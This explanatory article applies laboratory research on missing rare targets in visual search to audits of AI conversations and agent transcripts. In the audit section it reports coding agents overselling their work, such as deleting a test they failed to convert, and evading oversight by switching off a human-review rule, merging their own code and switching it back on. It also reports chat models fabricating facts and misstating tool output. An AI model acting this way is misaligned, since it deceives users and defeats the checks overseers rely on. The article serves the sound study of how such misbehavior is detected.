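# Missing rare targets in screening tasks and what it implies for audits of AI misbehavior

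## Rare targets, missed targets and audits of AI conversations

The low-prevalence effect is people's tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. It appears in jobs where someone inspects many mostly harmless items for the few that matter, such as screening luggage X-rays or mammograms. The best-known demonstration is a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, in which observers did a search task resembling baggage screening. According to the summary in *The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning* (Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown, 2013), observers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

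People who read logs of AI systems also search for rare targets. AI companies and outside researchers search large collections of conversations for cases in which the AI lied, faked a result or got around a safeguard, and most conversations contain none. Experiments with images cannot settle whether readers of transcripts miss a larger share of misbehavior when it is rare. If they do, the missed cases lower the published rates of AI misbehavior, because an audit can count only the cases that a person or model found.

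### The basic measures

Prevalence is the share of items in a stream that are targets. An observer judging the items one by one commits a miss by passing a target as clear, and a false alarm by reporting a harmless item as a target. The miss rate is the share of targets that the observer misses, and the hit rate is the share found, so the two add up to 100%. The false alarm rate is instead the share of harmless items that the observer reports as targets.

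| In a stream of 1,000 items | Half are targets | One in 100 is a target |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 500 | 10 |
| Targets found | 465 | 7 |
| Targets missed | 35 | 3 |
| Hit rate | 93% | 70% |
| Harmless items | 500 | 990 |
| False alarms | 35 | 8 |
| False alarm rate | 7% | 0.8% |

The hit rates in the table come from the 2005 experiment. Its observers made hardly any false alarms, so the false alarm figures are invented to show how the two kinds of error can trade off. The number of missed targets falls from 35 to 3 even though the miss rate quadruples, so a supervisor who counted only known mistakes would think the second reader was doing better.

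A lower hit rate can mean that an observer has become worse at telling targets from harmless items, or that the observer now wants more evidence before saying "target". Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of yes-or-no judgments, separates the two. Discriminability, written d′, measures how well an observer tells targets from non-targets, whatever their readiness to say "target". The decision criterion, written c, measures how much evidence the observer demands; a conservative criterion demands more. The formulas are

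d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

where z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a proportion p of the area below it. In the table d′ is just under 3 in both columns, while c moves from 0 to about 0.9. The observer on the right can tell the items apart as well as the observer on the left, and misses more because of a more conservative criterion.

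Real observers mostly fit that pattern. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons between low prevalence (1% to 30%) and medium prevalence (40% to 60%) from 29 publications on visual search. Rarity made the criterion more conservative by 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about 1.5 to 2.1). The difference in d′ was 0.13 standard deviations, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimated criterion shift may be somewhat inflated, since smaller studies tended to report larger shifts.

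Wolfe (2016) points out in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* that "sensitivity" usually means d′ to psychologists and the hit rate to doctors. The claim that sensitivity is unchanged when targets are rare is therefore roughly right if it refers to d′, but badly wrong if it refers to the hit rate.

### What a misbehavior audit is

A misbehavior audit is a review of sampled AI conversations, or of transcripts from AI agents working on longer tasks, to find or count cases of misbehavior. There are usually too many for people to read, so a language model does most of the reading. The auditors write a rubric that defines the misbehavior, and the model, acting as an AI judge, uses it to label each transcript.

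People still review transcripts at several points. They read random samples to learn what kinds of misbehavior occur or to estimate a rate directly, and in those samples targets appear at their natural prevalence. They also check the transcripts that the judge flagged. If the judge is any good, targets are more common there than in the whole stream, but this check can only remove false alarms, because the reviewers never see the cases the judge missed. Finally, people label a set of transcripts by hand, which is then used to score the judge. If a labeler overlooks a case that the judge catches, the catch is counted as the judge's error.

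*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from the research organization Transluce, includes all of these steps. It covers about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and change software for users. Some sessions came from a public dataset called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. The audit looked for two behaviors, overselling success and monitor evasion. An agent oversells success when it leaves the user believing that the work is more complete, or better checked, than the evidence in the transcript supports. In one session, the agent announced that it had converted a set of integration tests, but it had deleted one that it failed to convert. Monitor evasion means weakening a check on the agent's own work without the user's permission. One agent switched off the rule requiring human review before code could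 enter the main branch, merged its own changes, and then switched the rule back on.

The audit counted a case of overselling or monitor evasion as severe if it was flagrant (blatant and persistent, or with evidence of malicious intent) or had serious consequences, such as a destructive action that is hard to reverse or unreviewed code going into production. In the public sessions, the audit found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of 4,990. In Transluce's own traffic, the figures were 0.1% of 3,627 and 0.0% of 3,671, respectively. The rates therefore depend heavily on whose sessions are audited. Almost half of the severe monitor evasion came from a single user, possibly because that user had written explicit review rules that the agents could break.

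Anthropic's Opus 5, the final judge, assigned the labels behind these figures. The team chose the two behaviors by reading individual sessions, had Anthropic's Claude Fable expand a plain description of each into a detailed rubric, and edited the rubrics by hand. They ran the rubrics on 100 randomly chosen sessions, spot-checked the cases rated severe, and compared the output with a small set of hand-labeled transcripts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against every severe verdict and could overturn it, and people reviewed the disagreements.

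Most of this checking guards against false alarms, which Zhang describes as a deliberate aim for severe cases. Much less of it could have revealed missed cases. At a prevalence of 1.8%, a random draw of 100 sessions contains about two severe cases of overselling, and roughly one draw in six contains none. The comparison with hand-labeled transcripts could reveal cases that the judge overlooked, but that set was small, and the people who labeled it could have made mistakes. Some of the misbehavior was also hard to see because it involved lying by omission. For example, an agent might call code ready to merge without mentioning that it had never launched the required review, and the judge had to check the entire transcript to catch this. Under the rubrics, the judge also had to treat anything uncertain as not severe. For these reasons, the published rates are more likely to be too low than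 too high, though nobody has measured by how much.

### How rare the targets are

OpenAI has published misbehavior rates for ordinary chat. In June 2026 Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described a way to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. They cut off real conversations with an earlier model after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and audited the replies. To check the forecasts, they also measured misbehavior in real ChatGPT traffic after release, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 of these were with GPT-5.4. The labels again came from a model, GPT-5 Thinking, which graded the last reply in each conversation against a separate prompt for each of 20 categories. The sample left out business customers, coding traffic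 and conversations with attached files.

The most common category for GPT-5.4 was fabricated facts, where the model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates it is not. Per 100,000 replies, the graders found 322 cases of this, 259 of misrepresenting completed work, 247 of concealing uncertainty, 207 of misstating or inventing the output of tools, and 110 of disallowed sexual content. The rate was 35 for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search, and 3.7 for unsafe help involving self-harm or suicide.

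Breast cancer screening is a standard example of a search for rare targets and a useful comparison. Wolfe puts the rate at three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America, and Mitroff and Biggs, in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, put it at about five per 1,000.

| Target | Per 100,000 items | About one in |
|---|---|---|
| Severe monitor evasion, public coding sessions | 1,900 | 53 |
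| Severe overselling, public coding sessions | 1,800 | 56 |
| Breast cancer, women screened | 300–500 | 200–330 |
| Fabricated facts, GPT-5.4 replies | 322 | 310 |
| Misstated or invented tool output, GPT-5.4 replies | 207 | 480 |
| Calculator hacking, GPT-5.4 replies | 35 | 2,800 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm, GPT-5.4 replies | 3.7 | 27,000 |

The rows are only roughly comparable because their units differ. A coding session can run to hundreds of steps, any of which might contain the misbehavior, while the ChatGPT figures are for single replies. Even so, severe cases in coding sessions are several times as common as cancers in screening. The most common chat misbehavior is about as rare as cancer, and the other kinds are rarer, some by a factor of a hundred.

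Laboratory evidence becomes scarcer over the same range. Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues collected had targets in 2% to 5% of the images, and few went below 1%. The coding-agent rates are just below the well-studied range, and the calculator-hacking rate is far below it. Calculator hacking is closer in rarity to architectural distortion, a sign of possible breast cancer that Mitroff and Biggs singled out and that appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms. In their own data, from millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport security, players detected such ultra-rare items very poorly.

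At these rates, an audit's conclusions can depend on an assumption about what it misses. Williams and colleagues predicted in advance that GPT-5.4 would show no new type of misbehavior in about 0.003% or more of ChatGPT replies, and their audit of real traffic found none. The threshold depends on the assumption that the audit would surface any new type occurring at least ten times in roughly 700,000 sampled replies. As support, they report that their automated audit, applied to an earlier release, would have caught calculator hacking before launch. They describe this as limited evidence because calculator hacking is a single, relatively common behavior.

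### Few finds and missed finds

Even a perfect reader finds few rare targets, because there are few to find. About 18 in 1,000 public coding sessions contain severe overselling, so a reader who overlooks nothing will report 18. The low-prevalence effect reduces that number further, because a human reader finds a smaller share of the 18 than the same reader would if such sessions were common. With the hit rate that observers in the 2005 experiment reached when half the images held a target, the reader would find about 17. With the hit rate they reached at 1% prevalence, the reader would find 12 or 13. Those observers were searching pictures, so the figures only illustrate how large the loss could be.

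Reading more sessions makes up for the scarcity of cases and narrows the margin of error, but it doesn't correct for the cases an auditor misses. With 10,000 sessions instead of 1,000, an auditor who misses nothing would find about 180 cases and could estimate the rate with some precision. An auditor who catches 70% of cases would find about 126 and, without correcting for the misses, would report a rate of 1.3% instead of the true 1.8%.

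The count of 126 finds doesn't show how many cases were missed, because it would be the same whether the stream held 126 cases or 180. Wolfe describes the same difficulty in radiology, where researchers may never learn about a patient whose cancer the reader missed. When a reader wrongly passes a coding session as clean, it is grouped with the thousands that really were clean.

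## Laboratory experiments on searching for rare targets

Unlike an auditor, the experimenter in a laboratory search task decides which items contain a target, and can therefore record every miss. The experimenter can also make targets rarer without changing the rest of the task, which would be hard to do in a working hospital or airport.

### The standard experiment

Most of these experiments follow the same plan. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) describes a typical version, in which 20 young adults looked for tools among pictures of other things. On each trial, a cross appeared in the middle of the screen for half a second, and then 3, 6, 12 or 18 small gray photographs replaced it, partly blurred and turned at random angles. They showed toys, clothing, birds, fruit and vegetables, and on some trials one showed a tool, such as a hammer or a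 drill. Observers searched for as long as they liked and then pressed one key for "target present" or another for "target absent". The display vanished, and the next one appeared half a second later.

Every observer completed three blocks of trials. A tool appeared in 50% of the 200 displays in one block, 10% of the 200 in another, and 2% of the 1,000 in the third. Half of the observers went from the most common targets to the rarest and half went in the opposite order, so practice and fatigue could not account for a difference between the blocks. A message on the screen told observers whether prevalence would be high, medium or low, and the instructions warned them against answering "absent" automatically. The session took about 80 minutes.

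The third block has to be long because 1,000 displays at 2% prevalence contain only 20 targets. At 1% prevalence, showing 20 targets would take 2,000 displays. Even a session long enough to tire observers therefore gives only a rough estimate of how often any one of them misses rare targets.

In many versions of the experiment, the computer tells observers after each answer whether they were right. Fleck and Mitroff gave no such feedback.

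In all of these tasks, the display normally stays on the screen until the observer answers. Wolfe contrasts this with older vigilance experiments, where people watched for signals that soon disappeared. People miss rare signals in those experiments too, but someone who looks away for a moment may lose the chance to see one. An observer in a search task can keep looking, and so can a person reading a transcript.

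### The 2005 experiment and its successors

Fleck and Mitroff modeled their task on the 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, which gave feedback after every answer and lowered prevalence to 1%. Wolfe and his colleagues linked the rise in misses, from 7% to 30%, to the time observers spent on displays without a target. They proposed that a long run of correct "absent" answers leads observers to stop searching sooner and sooner, until they give up in less time than they need, on average, to find a target. The response times fitted this explanation, as observers answered faster just before a miss than just before a find, and slowed down again after a miss.

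Wolfe and a larger team followed this up in 2007 with *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, a series of experiments with simulated baggage X-rays. Observers again missed far more targets at a prevalence of 1% or 2% than at 50%, and the team attributed the difference to the decision criterion rather than to d′. The team also tried to remove the effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one of their seven manipulations helped observers find more rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. Caruso and colleagues cite the 2007 work among the studies in which changing only the prevalence raised miss rates from about 10% to between 30% and 40%.

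Cluttered pictures of luggage are hard to search however common the targets are, so the effect might depend on difficult images. Rich and colleagues tested this in 2008 with very simple displays. In one experiment, observers looked for a letter T among Ls. The two letters consist of the same strokes, so finding the T takes effort, and search slows as the number of letters grows. In another experiment, the target was a line that stood out from the others, which observers can spot almost immediately however many lines there are. In both experiments, observers missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare.

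But the two kinds of display seemed to produce misses for different reasons. Rich and colleagues concluded that observers searching for the T gave up too early, whereas observers searching for the line mostly pressed the wrong key. To check this, they made observers wait for a minimum time before answering. The delay eliminated the prevalence effect in the line task but not in the letter task.

They also ran an experiment in which every display contained a target and the observer reported which way it was turned. With two possible answers, observers made more errors on the rare one. With four, the effect disappeared. Because every display contained a target, the extra errors can't have come from wrong "absent" answers. The result suggests that choosing between two keys, one of which is nearly always right, is itself a source of error.

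### Do observers miss the target or press the wrong key?

Fleck and Mitroff thought that wrong key presses might explain most of the effect. Someone who has answered "absent" fifty times in a row may press that key again and notice the target an instant too late. Such a miss is an error of action, not a failure to notice the target. To separate the two, they gave half of their observers an extra key that reversed the answer to the previous display. The other half could not correct their answers.

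| | Half are targets | One in 10 is a target | One in 50 is a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displays per observer | 200 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Targets per observer | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Miss rate, group without the extra key | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| Miss rate, group with the key, before corrections | 8% | 19% | 27% |
| Miss rate, group with the key, after corrections | 4% | 10% | 10% |

Without the extra key, the results closely matched those of 2005. With the key, the miss rate for the rarest targets fell from 27% to 10%, and observers made 94% of their corrections to misses. Observers without the key also seemed to notice some of their errors. After missing a rare target, they spent 161 milliseconds longer on the next display than on the one before the target, although they received no on-screen feedback about the miss.

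Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence does not affect the error rate when observers can correct themselves, but their data support a weaker claim. After corrections, observers missed 10% of the rarest targets and 4% of the common ones. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23), but with ten observers who each saw 20 of the rarest targets, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real difference. The group at first missed about 54 of its 200 rarest targets and then recovered about 34, leaving about 20 that observers either never noticed or never went back to correct.

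The 2007 experiments by Wolfe's team gave a further reason for doubt, because miss rates stayed fairly high even when observers slowed down to avoid a penalty for answering too fast. Fleck and Mitroff, who had seen these results before publication, offered three possible explanations. Keeping track of one's own speed is a second task that might interfere with the search. Observers might also have avoided the penalty by waiting before they started to search, which would have given them no extra time to look. Finally, the delay might have been too short to overcome the habit of answering "absent".

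In 2009, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe gave observers a correction key to change their previous answer while searching harder images, and the observers still missed rare targets more often than common ones. Together with the results from the letter and line displays, this suggests that the share of misses due to hasty key presses depends on the difficulty of the search. When a target is obvious at a glance, the main risk is that the observer presses the key before noticing it. In a cluttered image, an observer can move on without ever having looked at the target, and then has no reason to use the correction key.

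The implications for audits depend on which kind of miss is more common. Observers in Fleck and Mitroff's task took less than three seconds per display on average. Fleck and Mitroff point out that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and read fewer than 100 images a day, so a reflexive key press is unlikely to explain what radiologists miss. It is even less likely to explain what a reader misses in a coding session with hundreds of steps. If hasty key presses accounted for the whole effect, auditors could largely ignore it. The misses that persisted with harder images matter more to auditors, because a long transcript is more like a cluttered image than a single odd line.

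### What the experiments show when pooled

In Fleck and Mitroff's group without the extra key, the false alarm rate fell from 0.70% to 0.22% to 0.06% as targets became rarer. Combined with the miss rates, these figures give a d′ of about 3.7 at all three prevalences, while the criterion c rises from 0.6 to 1.0 to 1.4, which is almost exactly the pattern expected from a pure criterion shift. But the false alarm rates come from only about seven, four and six false alarms, so one or two more in any block would have changed the result noticeably. Single experiments of this size can't settle whether discriminability changes.

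The meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues pools many of these experiments. It expresses each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between observers, with a small correction for sample size. The criterion shift of 1.8 standard deviations is a g of −1.80. The minus sign means that observers use a more conservative criterion when targets are rare. If criteria follow a normal curve, the average observer at low prevalence demands more evidence than about 96% of observers do at medium prevalence. The shift can't be converted directly into a miss rate, because the number of extra misses also depends on how hard the targets are to see.

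The size of the shift varied widely between studies. Caruso and colleagues estimate that a new study would probably find a g between −3.50 and −0.10, so the direction of the shift is much more predictable than its size. The average difference in d′ was close to zero, but the likely range for a new study was −0.66 to 0.92, so discriminability may still fall or rise in a particular task.

They then looked for features of the experiments that went with larger or smaller shifts. One was feedback. The criterion shift was 0.97 standard deviations larger in experiments that gave feedback after every answer than in those that gave none. The confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 1.86, so the difference could be anywhere from negligible to very large. Experiments with and without feedback may also have differed in other ways.

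Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, ran the same search for a T among Ls with and without feedback, with targets in either 80% or 20% of the displays. The 106 participants who received feedback missed more targets when targets were rarer. The 98 who received none showed no reliable change in misses but made more false alarms. However, Fleck and Mitroff found a large low-prevalence effect without feedback, so feedback is not always necessary. Their observers knew from the on-screen message that targets would be rare, and Caruso and colleagues suggest that feedback works by giving observers the same knowledge. People who review transcripts seldom learn whether a particular judgment was right, but they usually know that misbehavior is uncommon.

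The other feature was the gap in prevalence between the two conditions. Each additional percentage point was associated with a further criterion shift of 0.054 standard deviations. The gaps ranged from 25 to 48 points, so the expected shift was about 1.2 standard deviations larger for the widest gap than for the narrowest. Observers seem to adjust to how rare the targets are instead of switching to a single "rare target" mode.

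Caruso and colleagues found no significant differences between novices and professionals, between kinds of image, or between tasks with and without time limits. A 2017 meta-analysis by Todd Horowitz, which used 37 effects from 13 publications, had found smaller criterion shifts for simulated baggage and larger ones for simple shapes. Unlike the newer analysis, it did not describe any adjustment for effects that came from the same publication. However, the newer analysis had too few studies of shapes for a reliable comparison. Its result for professionals also doesn't show that experience makes no difference, only that these experiments haven't demonstrated one.

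Caruso and colleagues ran 24 tests for such features. At the usual 5% threshold, about one would be significant by chance, and two were. The feedback result deserves more trust than that comparison suggests because it concerns the main hypothesis and agrees with Cox's experiments, but its p-value of 0.034 is not strong evidence by itself.

The larger criterion shifts in smaller studies could mean that small studies with weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the tasks are the more likely cause. They argue that missing studies could hardly reverse such a large average effect. This is convincing about the effect's direction, but its size is less certain. They could use only 62 of the roughly 140 effects that met their criteria, because the other publications did not report enough data.

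The finding on d′ also has a technical weakness. The signal detection formulas give no finite value for an observer who makes no false alarms. In those cases Caruso and colleagues followed a standard convention of replacing the zero false alarm rate with 1/(2N), where N is the number of displays without a target. In blocks like Fleck and Mitroff's, N is 100 when half of the displays contain targets and 980 when one in 50 does. If an observer made no false alarms in either block and had the same hit rate in both, the convention would make d′ appear to rise by 0.7 and c by 0.35 at low prevalence. It could therefore hide a real loss of discriminability and exaggerate the criterion shift. How much this affected the averages depends on how many observers made no false alarms. Another choice worked in the opposite direction. When the same people did both conditions and the correlation between their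 scores was unknown, the team used a formula that understates the effect.

### From the laboratory to working conditions

These experiments can show that a change in prevalence causes a change in the miss rate. The same people search the same kinds of display, the experimenter changes how many contain a target, and the order of the blocks varies from one observer to the next. When the miss rate triples, as it did for Fleck and Mitroff's observers, the change in prevalence is responsible. Records from a hospital or an airport rarely support that conclusion, because places where targets are rare tend to differ in other ways from places where they are common.

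The observers, however, were mostly untrained and took part for an hour or two. A professional may spend years searching for rare targets, and a short block of trials can't show whether the criterion would keep drifting over that time or settle. The stakes were also low. Fleck and Mitroff paid their observers $15 or gave them course credit, and asked them to imagine that the tools were dangerous. Someone who could be blamed for missing a bomb might search longer, but might also be under pressure to work quickly.

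The images were simpler than most real material. Manavalan, Lee and Vilares (2026), in *The influence of visibility and prevalence rate on visual search*, note that researchers have studied the effect mainly with fully visible displays, whereas in real searches the target may be partly hidden. The targets were also clear-cut. A hammer is a tool, so observers didn't have to decide where the category ends. A reader looking for overselling in a coding session has to decide whether an agent's optimistic summary was misleading, and careful readers may disagree. These experiments can't show how rarity affects such judgments.

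The largest gap in the evidence is at very low prevalence. The relationship that Caruso and colleagues found between prevalence and criterion can't safely be extended far below the 2% to 5% range where most of their data lie. Taken literally, it implies that a drop from 2% to 0.2% would shift the criterion by only another 0.1 standard deviations, because the difference from 50% hardly changes. The smartphone game about airport security suggests that detection falls much more steeply. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The game was not a controlled comparison, and some of the rarest items may have been harder to recognize. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that miss rates level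 off below 1% prevalence, where most of the measured kinds of chat misbehavior lie.

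## Explanations of why rare targets are missed

Observers may miss rare targets more often than common ones because they demand more evidence before reporting a target, stop looking too soon, look straight at the target without recognizing it, or are thinking about something else. These causes affect response times and eye movements differently, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### The ideal criterion

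Signal detection theory represents what an observer sees in an item as a single amount of evidence that the item is a target. In the standard model, evidence from harmless items follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and evidence from targets follows a normal distribution with the same standard deviation and a mean of d′. Because the distributions overlap, some harmless items look more suspicious than some targets. Moving the criterion, which is the amount of evidence needed to call an item a target, therefore reduces misses only by adding false alarms, or the reverse.

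The best place for the criterion depends on the prevalence, p, and on what each kind of error costs. An observer who wants the lowest total cost should report an item when the expected cost of passing it exceeds the expected cost of reporting it. By Bayes' rule, this happens when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a target as from a harmless item, where

β = [(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

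For two normal distributions with equal spread, the ideal criterion is then

c = ln β / d′

Here c is the distance from the midpoint between the two means. The miss rate is the part of the target distribution that lies below the criterion, which is Φ(c − d′/2), where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard normal curve below z. For a fairly hard task with a d′ of 2, the formulas give these results:

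| Prevalence | Cost of a miss | β | Ideal c | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Same as a false alarm | 1 | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | Same as a false alarm | 9 | 1.1 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | Same as a false alarm | 99 | 2.3 | 90% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 99 times a false alarm | 1 | 0 | 16% | 16% |

At 1% prevalence, an observer who misses 90% of targets may be minimizing total errors rather than being negligent. Among 10,000 items, the ideal observer misses 90 of the 100 targets and raises about 5 false alarms, for a total of about 95 errors. Keeping the criterion that was ideal at 50% prevalence would cut the misses to 16 but produce about 1,570 false alarms. An observer who reported no targets would make 100 errors, only five more than the ideal observer.

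If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the strict criterion does almost three times as much harm as the neutral one. A criterion that misses most rare targets can therefore suit the observer's weighting of the two errors but not the institution's. Wolfe makes a similar point about cancer and airport screening, where a drop in false alarms does not easily make up for a rise in misses. A transcript reader who has to defend every flag and never hears about missed cases has reason to act as though misses mattered little, but the organization that commissioned the audit may consider a miss far worse than an unnecessary second look.

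Dividing by d′ means an ideal observer relies more on prevalence when targets are hard to tell from harmless items. At 1% prevalence, if misses and false alarms are equally bad, the ideal miss rate is about 51% for a d′ of 3. For a d′ of 1 it is nearly 100%, because the evidence is almost never strong enough to outweigh the odds against a target.

The formula also applies to prevalences lower than most laboratories have tested. Each tenfold fall in prevalence adds about 2.3 to ln β, so the ideal criterion rises by roughly the same amount each time, however rare targets already are. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) cites Mitroff and Biggs's smartphone data as evidence that hit rates fall with the logarithm of prevalence. An ideal observer's hit rate would fall in broadly the same way.

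Real observers shift their criterion in the ideal direction, but not always as far as the ideal. At the d′ of 3.7 that Fleck and Mitroff's observers achieved, a fall in prevalence from 50% to 2% should raise c by about 1.05 if the costs of the two errors stay the same, whatever those costs are. Their observers' c rose by about 0.8, or very roughly three-quarters of the ideal shift. Their criterion was also stricter than the equal-cost ideal in every block, including the one where half of the displays held a tool. Stopping the search early would produce extra misses like these, but a model with a single criterion doesn't describe when people stop.

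### A criterion and a quitting threshold

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, proposed that prevalence changes both the criterion for judging an object to be a target and the threshold for quitting the search. In their model, an observer picks out one object at a time and compares it with the criterion. If the object passes, the observer answers "present" and ends the search. If it fails, the observer can move on to another object. A signal to quit builds up during the search, and the observer gives up and answers "absent" once the signal reaches the quitting threshold. When targets become rare, the criterion for each object rises and the quitting threshold falls, and both changes lead to more misses.

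Wolfe and Van Wert tested this explanation against a simpler one, that people quickly and carelessly give whichever answer is usually right. They ran a simulated baggage search in which 98% of the bags contained a target. The simpler explanation predicts that observers would rush their "present" answers, but they didn't. A lower criterion led them to make more false alarms, as the signal detection formula predicts when β falls well below 1. They also took much longer over the rare "absent" answers, which a higher quitting threshold explains.

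In a second experiment, prevalence rose and fell smoothly over 1,000 trials. Observers' decision criterion and the time they took to answer "absent" changed with prevalence, while d′ and the time they took to answer "present" stayed level. A model with one overall criterion can explain the errors in these experiments, but not why only the "absent" times changed.

The two settings are harder to tell apart from ordinary accuracy figures. Suppose an observer inspects all ten objects in every display, recognizes 90% of the targets inspected, and mistakes one harmless object in 1,000 for a target. The signal detection formulas, applied to whole displays, give a d′ of 3.6 and a c of 0.5. Now suppose the observer judges each object as before but stops after seven of the ten. The hit rate falls to 63%, c rises to 1.1, and d′ drops to 2.8. A more conservative c for whole displays therefore does not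 prove that the observer now needs more evidence to call an object a target.

Early quitting lowers d′ in this example, but Caruso and colleagues found almost no average change in d′. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that early quitting causes most of the misses. Early quitting may matter less than it does in the example, or the correction for observers who make no false alarms may be hiding a real fall in d′.

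### Targets never looked at and targets not recognized

Eye tracking provides a more direct test. If an observer's gaze never lands on a missed target, the miss was a search failure, which early quitting could explain. If the observer looks at the target and still answers "absent", the miss was a recognition failure, which suggests that the cause was the criterion for judging individual objects. Wolfe says radiology researchers further divide recognition failures by whether the reader's gaze stayed on the abnormality for more than about half a second. They have traditionally thought that search failures, brief looks and long looks each account for about a third of misses.

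Earlier studies gave strong evidence that rarity makes people quit sooner, but little direct evidence that it changes how they judge an object they are looking at. Peltier and Becker (2016) tracked observers' eyes at high, medium and low prevalence. As prevalence fell, observers more often looked at a target without recognizing it, which supports the object-by-object criterion. When targets were rare, observers also looked at them longer before deciding, and spent less time on harmless objects.

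Signal detection theory does not cover these decision times, so Peltier and Becker preferred a drift diffusion model, in which evidence about an object accumulates until it reaches one of two boundaries, "target" or "not a target". If rarity makes the "target" boundary farther away relative to the other, observers dismiss harmless objects faster and accept real targets more slowly. They also sometimes dismiss a target because random variation in the evidence takes it to the wrong boundary first. This is still a shift in criterion, but it explains the pattern of gaze as well as the errors.

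Most misses were nevertheless search failures. According to Becker and colleagues, observers in that study had never looked at the target in 76% of their misses at 10% prevalence. This does not mean that early quitting caused 76% of the increase in misses at low prevalence, because observers fail to look at some targets even when targets are common.

In other experiments, recognition failures account for more of the misses. *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation* (Godwin, Menneer and colleagues, 2015) describes earlier work by the same group, in which observers searched for a rare and a common target at the same time and looked at most of the rare targets they missed. This design keeps the chance of finding a target fairly high, so observers have less reason to quit early, and the remaining misses are more likely to be recognition failures. The balance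 between early quitting and recognition failure therefore depends on the task. A conference abstract, *Fixated but Failed to See*, puts the chance that observers look at a target without reporting it at 2% to 34% across studies, depending on how rare, conspicuous and precisely defined the target is.

Observers miss rare targets more often than common ones even when they cannot quit a search early. Hout, Walenchok and colleagues (2015), in *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect*, compared ordinary search, with eye tracking, to passive viewing tasks in which pictures appeared rapidly one after another. The experimenter controlled how long each stream lasted, so observers could not save time by giving up, yet they still missed more of the rare targets. Peltier and Becker found the same pattern in a rapid stream of images. These results rule out early quitting as the only cause,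 and they are hard to attribute to a careless "absent" key press that cuts a search short.

In their 2019 review of airport search, *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues concluded that when targets are rare, observers are more likely to miss the target without looking at it and less likely to recognize it when they do look. They also inspect fewer objects and take longer to reach the target.

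A person reading a transcript could fail in either way, by skimming past the step where a coding agent deleted a test or by reading that step and accepting the agent's explanation for it. The eye-tracking experiments used pictures, so they can't show which failure is more common in text. The difference matters because making people read every line would address only the first.

### Expectation, cues and guesses

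When targets are rare, observers expect them less and see them less often, and either could make a target harder to recognize. A person who has not seen a target for an hour may have a weaker mental picture of it, regardless of how likely they think one is to appear.

Godwin and colleagues separated the two with 16 participants, who searched for a colored letter T. Two types of display alternated, one containing a target 95% of the time and the other 5%, and participants knew which was coming. In one condition the T had the same color in both types, so participants kept seeing what the target looked like in the 95% displays. In the other, the rare T had its own color, so participants seldom saw a T in that color.

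Expectation alone affected recognition. When the color was the same throughout, the odds that participants recognized a T after looking at it were about 2.7 times lower in displays where they did not expect one. When the rare T also had its own color, the odds were about eight times lower. Participants took longer to confirm a rare target only when it had its own color. Prevalence did not affect how soon they first looked at the T, which again suggests that misses in this task were failures of recognition, not search. The exact ratios are uncertain because there were so few participants.

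Ishibashi, Kita and Wolfe tried to change observers' expectations by showing a cue before each display that indicated the chance of a target. Godwin and colleagues report that these cues had only weak effects, whereas feedback after each display on whether the answer was right had strong effects. They suggest that the visual system estimates prevalence from what observers actually encounter, and that an indirect cue cannot override this estimate. If they are right, telling a reviewer that a batch is full of misbehavior would have less effect than giving the reviewer a batch that actually contains a lot of it.

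Expectations about how common targets are can also affect the answer people give after they stop searching. In *Prevalence-Based Decisions Undermine Visual Search* (2013), participants could click on the target or, if they hadn't seen it, press a button to say that one was present anyway. They used the button more when the search was difficult and when targets were common. The original two-threshold model doesn't allow for such guesses, because an observer who gives up without finding anything always answers "absent". Guessing offers another explanation for false alarms at high prevalence and for misses at low prevalence, where an observer who is unsure whether the search was thorough enough will do better, on average, by guessing "absent".

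### Searches that never end

Radar operators and people watching security cameras monitor a continuous display and respond when something appears. They don't search a series of separate images, so they have no individual search to quit early. If early quitting causes most of the low-prevalence effect, the effect should be much smaller in tasks like these.

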